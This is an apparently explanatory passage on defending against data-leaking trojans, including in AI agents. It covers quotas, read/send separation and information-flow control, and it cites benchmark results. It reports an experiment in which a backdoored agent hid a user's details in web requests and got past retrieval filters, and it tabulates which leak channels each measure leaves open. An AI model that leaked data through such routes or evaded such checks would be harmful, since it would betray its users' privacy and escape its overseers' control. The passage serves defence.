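Keeping the key in a separate security chip also helps, because the chip can encrypt and decrypt on request without releasing the key. A trojan in the main program then has no key to send. It can still leak the messages the chip decrypts, but these are larger than a key, and a channel of one bit a second carries only about 11 kilobytes a day. The leak also ends when the owner removes the program, whereas a stolen key keeps working until the owner changes it.

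Owners can also slow a channel down by randomising the clock that programs see, which makes timing signals harder to read. The guide reports that this slowed one computer by 5% to 6%. Running extra programs to create noise can also reduce the capacity of typical channels by up to 75%. That would protect a large archive fairly well, but a 128-bit key leaking at one bit a second would still be lost in about nine minutes instead of two.

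### Limits on outgoing traffic

A trojan with an open internet connection doesn't need a covert channel. At a megabyte a second, it could send a gigabyte in 17 minutes. The owner should therefore close the ordinary routes before dealing with slower, covert ones.

Many components need no outside connection, and most others need only a few destinations, so other connections can be blocked. A payroll program, for example, may need to reach only a bank. Approving a whole website can allow too much, as ChainDrop's use of GitHub showed, and it would be safer to approve particular accounts there. A quota limits how much a trojan can send through the approved connections. If a search tool may send 20 requests a day of up to 50 characters each, a trojan can put at most 1,000 characters a day into them, which is enough for about 30 keys. At that rate, sending a megabyte would take almost three years.

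Zhang and Pei, who built the agent that hid a user's details in web requests, list four remedies:

- restrict web tools to approved servers, with quotas on the amount and randomness of the data in each request
- flag tool calls that contain long unreadable strings or anything taken from the agent's notes
- stop any one sequence of actions from both reading private notes and contacting an arbitrary address without special permission
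- check where a model came from, and scan it for backdoors in its tool calls as well as its text

They did not test any of these. The filters they tested examine the text an agent retrieves from the web, and none stopped the leak, which went out in the agent's requests.

Their appendix explains why the first two remedies are difficult. A general research assistant has to reach many sites, so limiting it to a short list would make it much less useful. Many honest programs also send encoded strings, so checking for them would raise many false alarms. Users can't easily check requests themselves, because they usually approve a tool once rather than each request, and the screen often cuts off long addresses. These objections are weaker for an agent with one narrow job, such as booking meeting rooms.

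Separating reading from sending looks like the most promising of the four, because it applies the Bell–La Padula rule to an agent. The agent may search the web before it opens the private notes, but it may not contact the outside afterwards. Alternatively, the owner can use one agent to read the notes and another to search. Lampson's rule about calling other programs then applies, because a reading agent that can send free text can put a secret in a question, and the searching agent will pass it on. The owner has to restrict those messages too, for instance to a fixed list of requests.

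### What the rules cost an AI agent

Information-flow control automates this kind of rule. The system labels data as private when it enters, keeps the label on everything derived from it, and checks the label before each tool call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, a design that separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track which values depend on which. To guard against a trojan, the labelling has to happen outside the model, since a tampered model could mislabel its own output.

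A language model's answer may depend on anything the model has read, so a cautious system marks the whole answer as private if the model has read any private data. The label then spreads to every later step. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents, without using a real model. They measured the share of tool calls that the rules might block because the calls introduced private data or ran after private data had reached the agent.

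When five agents shared 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending every message through a coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator became labelled as private and passed the label on. Larger teams had a lower share, but linking every pair directly takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for 20, and the owner has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share in every layout, which supports the case for separation. No layout prevented the spread entirely, so the researchers concluded that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Any component that removes labels has to be trusted, and it carries the same risk as an exempt program in the Bell–La Padula model.

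Tests with real models show a larger drop in completed tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks and attacks. With only the benchmark's own defence, the agent completed 83.7% of the ordinary tasks. Adding a rule based on where each piece of data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and adding the information-flow rules of the FIDES system reduced it to 33.2%. The FIDES rules also forbid important actions after the agent has read untrusted text, which mainly protects against outsiders who try to manipulate it. A rule aimed only at leaks would probably reduce task completion less.

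How much these limits hinder an agent also depends on what happens to a blocked action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent with information-flow rules asked a person for approval instead of giving up. It completed as many tasks as an agent that needed approval for every important action, and it asked less often. Asking for approval is useful only if the person can see what the request contains.

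Most of these tests assume an uncompromised model that an outsider tries to trick. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing a trojan, because its testers inserted malicious tool calls directly, as if the model were already compromised. Only the rules outside the model could stop those calls. With simulated human approvals, these rules reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points.

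Some tasks conflict with the rules, such as a user's request that an agent send someone private information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested an agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that some kinds of task required weaker defences. Its system makes the programmer state each exception explicitly, so an examiner can at least list them. The paper also found gaps in CaMeL's defences.

### Channels that remain open

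| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations and quotas | Large leaks to unknown servers | Small leaks to approved servers, ciphertext, radio, power use |
| No writing to less secret places | Copying through files and messages | Trusted programs, shared resources, radio, power use |
| Separating reading from sending | Leaks by a single component | Messages between components, radio, power use |
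| Checks on tool calls | Recognisable secrets in requests | Disguised secrets, ciphertext, radio, power use |
| Noise and delays | Signals through shared resources | Slow leaks of keys, ciphertext, radio, power use |
| Replacing keys often | The traffic that each stolen key exposes | Documents, and keys that the adversary can predict |
| Keys in separate hardware | Key theft by other components | A trojan in that hardware |

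Network rules do not stop a trojan that transmits by radio, as the Moscow typewriters did, or through a chip's power use. The owner can instead make the signal harder to collect. Shielding weakens a radio signal, and a locked room keeps people with measuring equipment away from the chip. Neither works for a device that the adversary can hold, such as a lost payment card.

Ciphertext has to leave the system, and an adversary can record it on the way to an approved destination. Besides removing the program's random choices, an owner can encrypt each message twice, using independent keys and products from unrelated suppliers. The second product's encryption hides anything the first product's ciphertext might leak, and a trojan in the second product receives only ciphertext. An adversary would normally have to tamper with both products to read the message.
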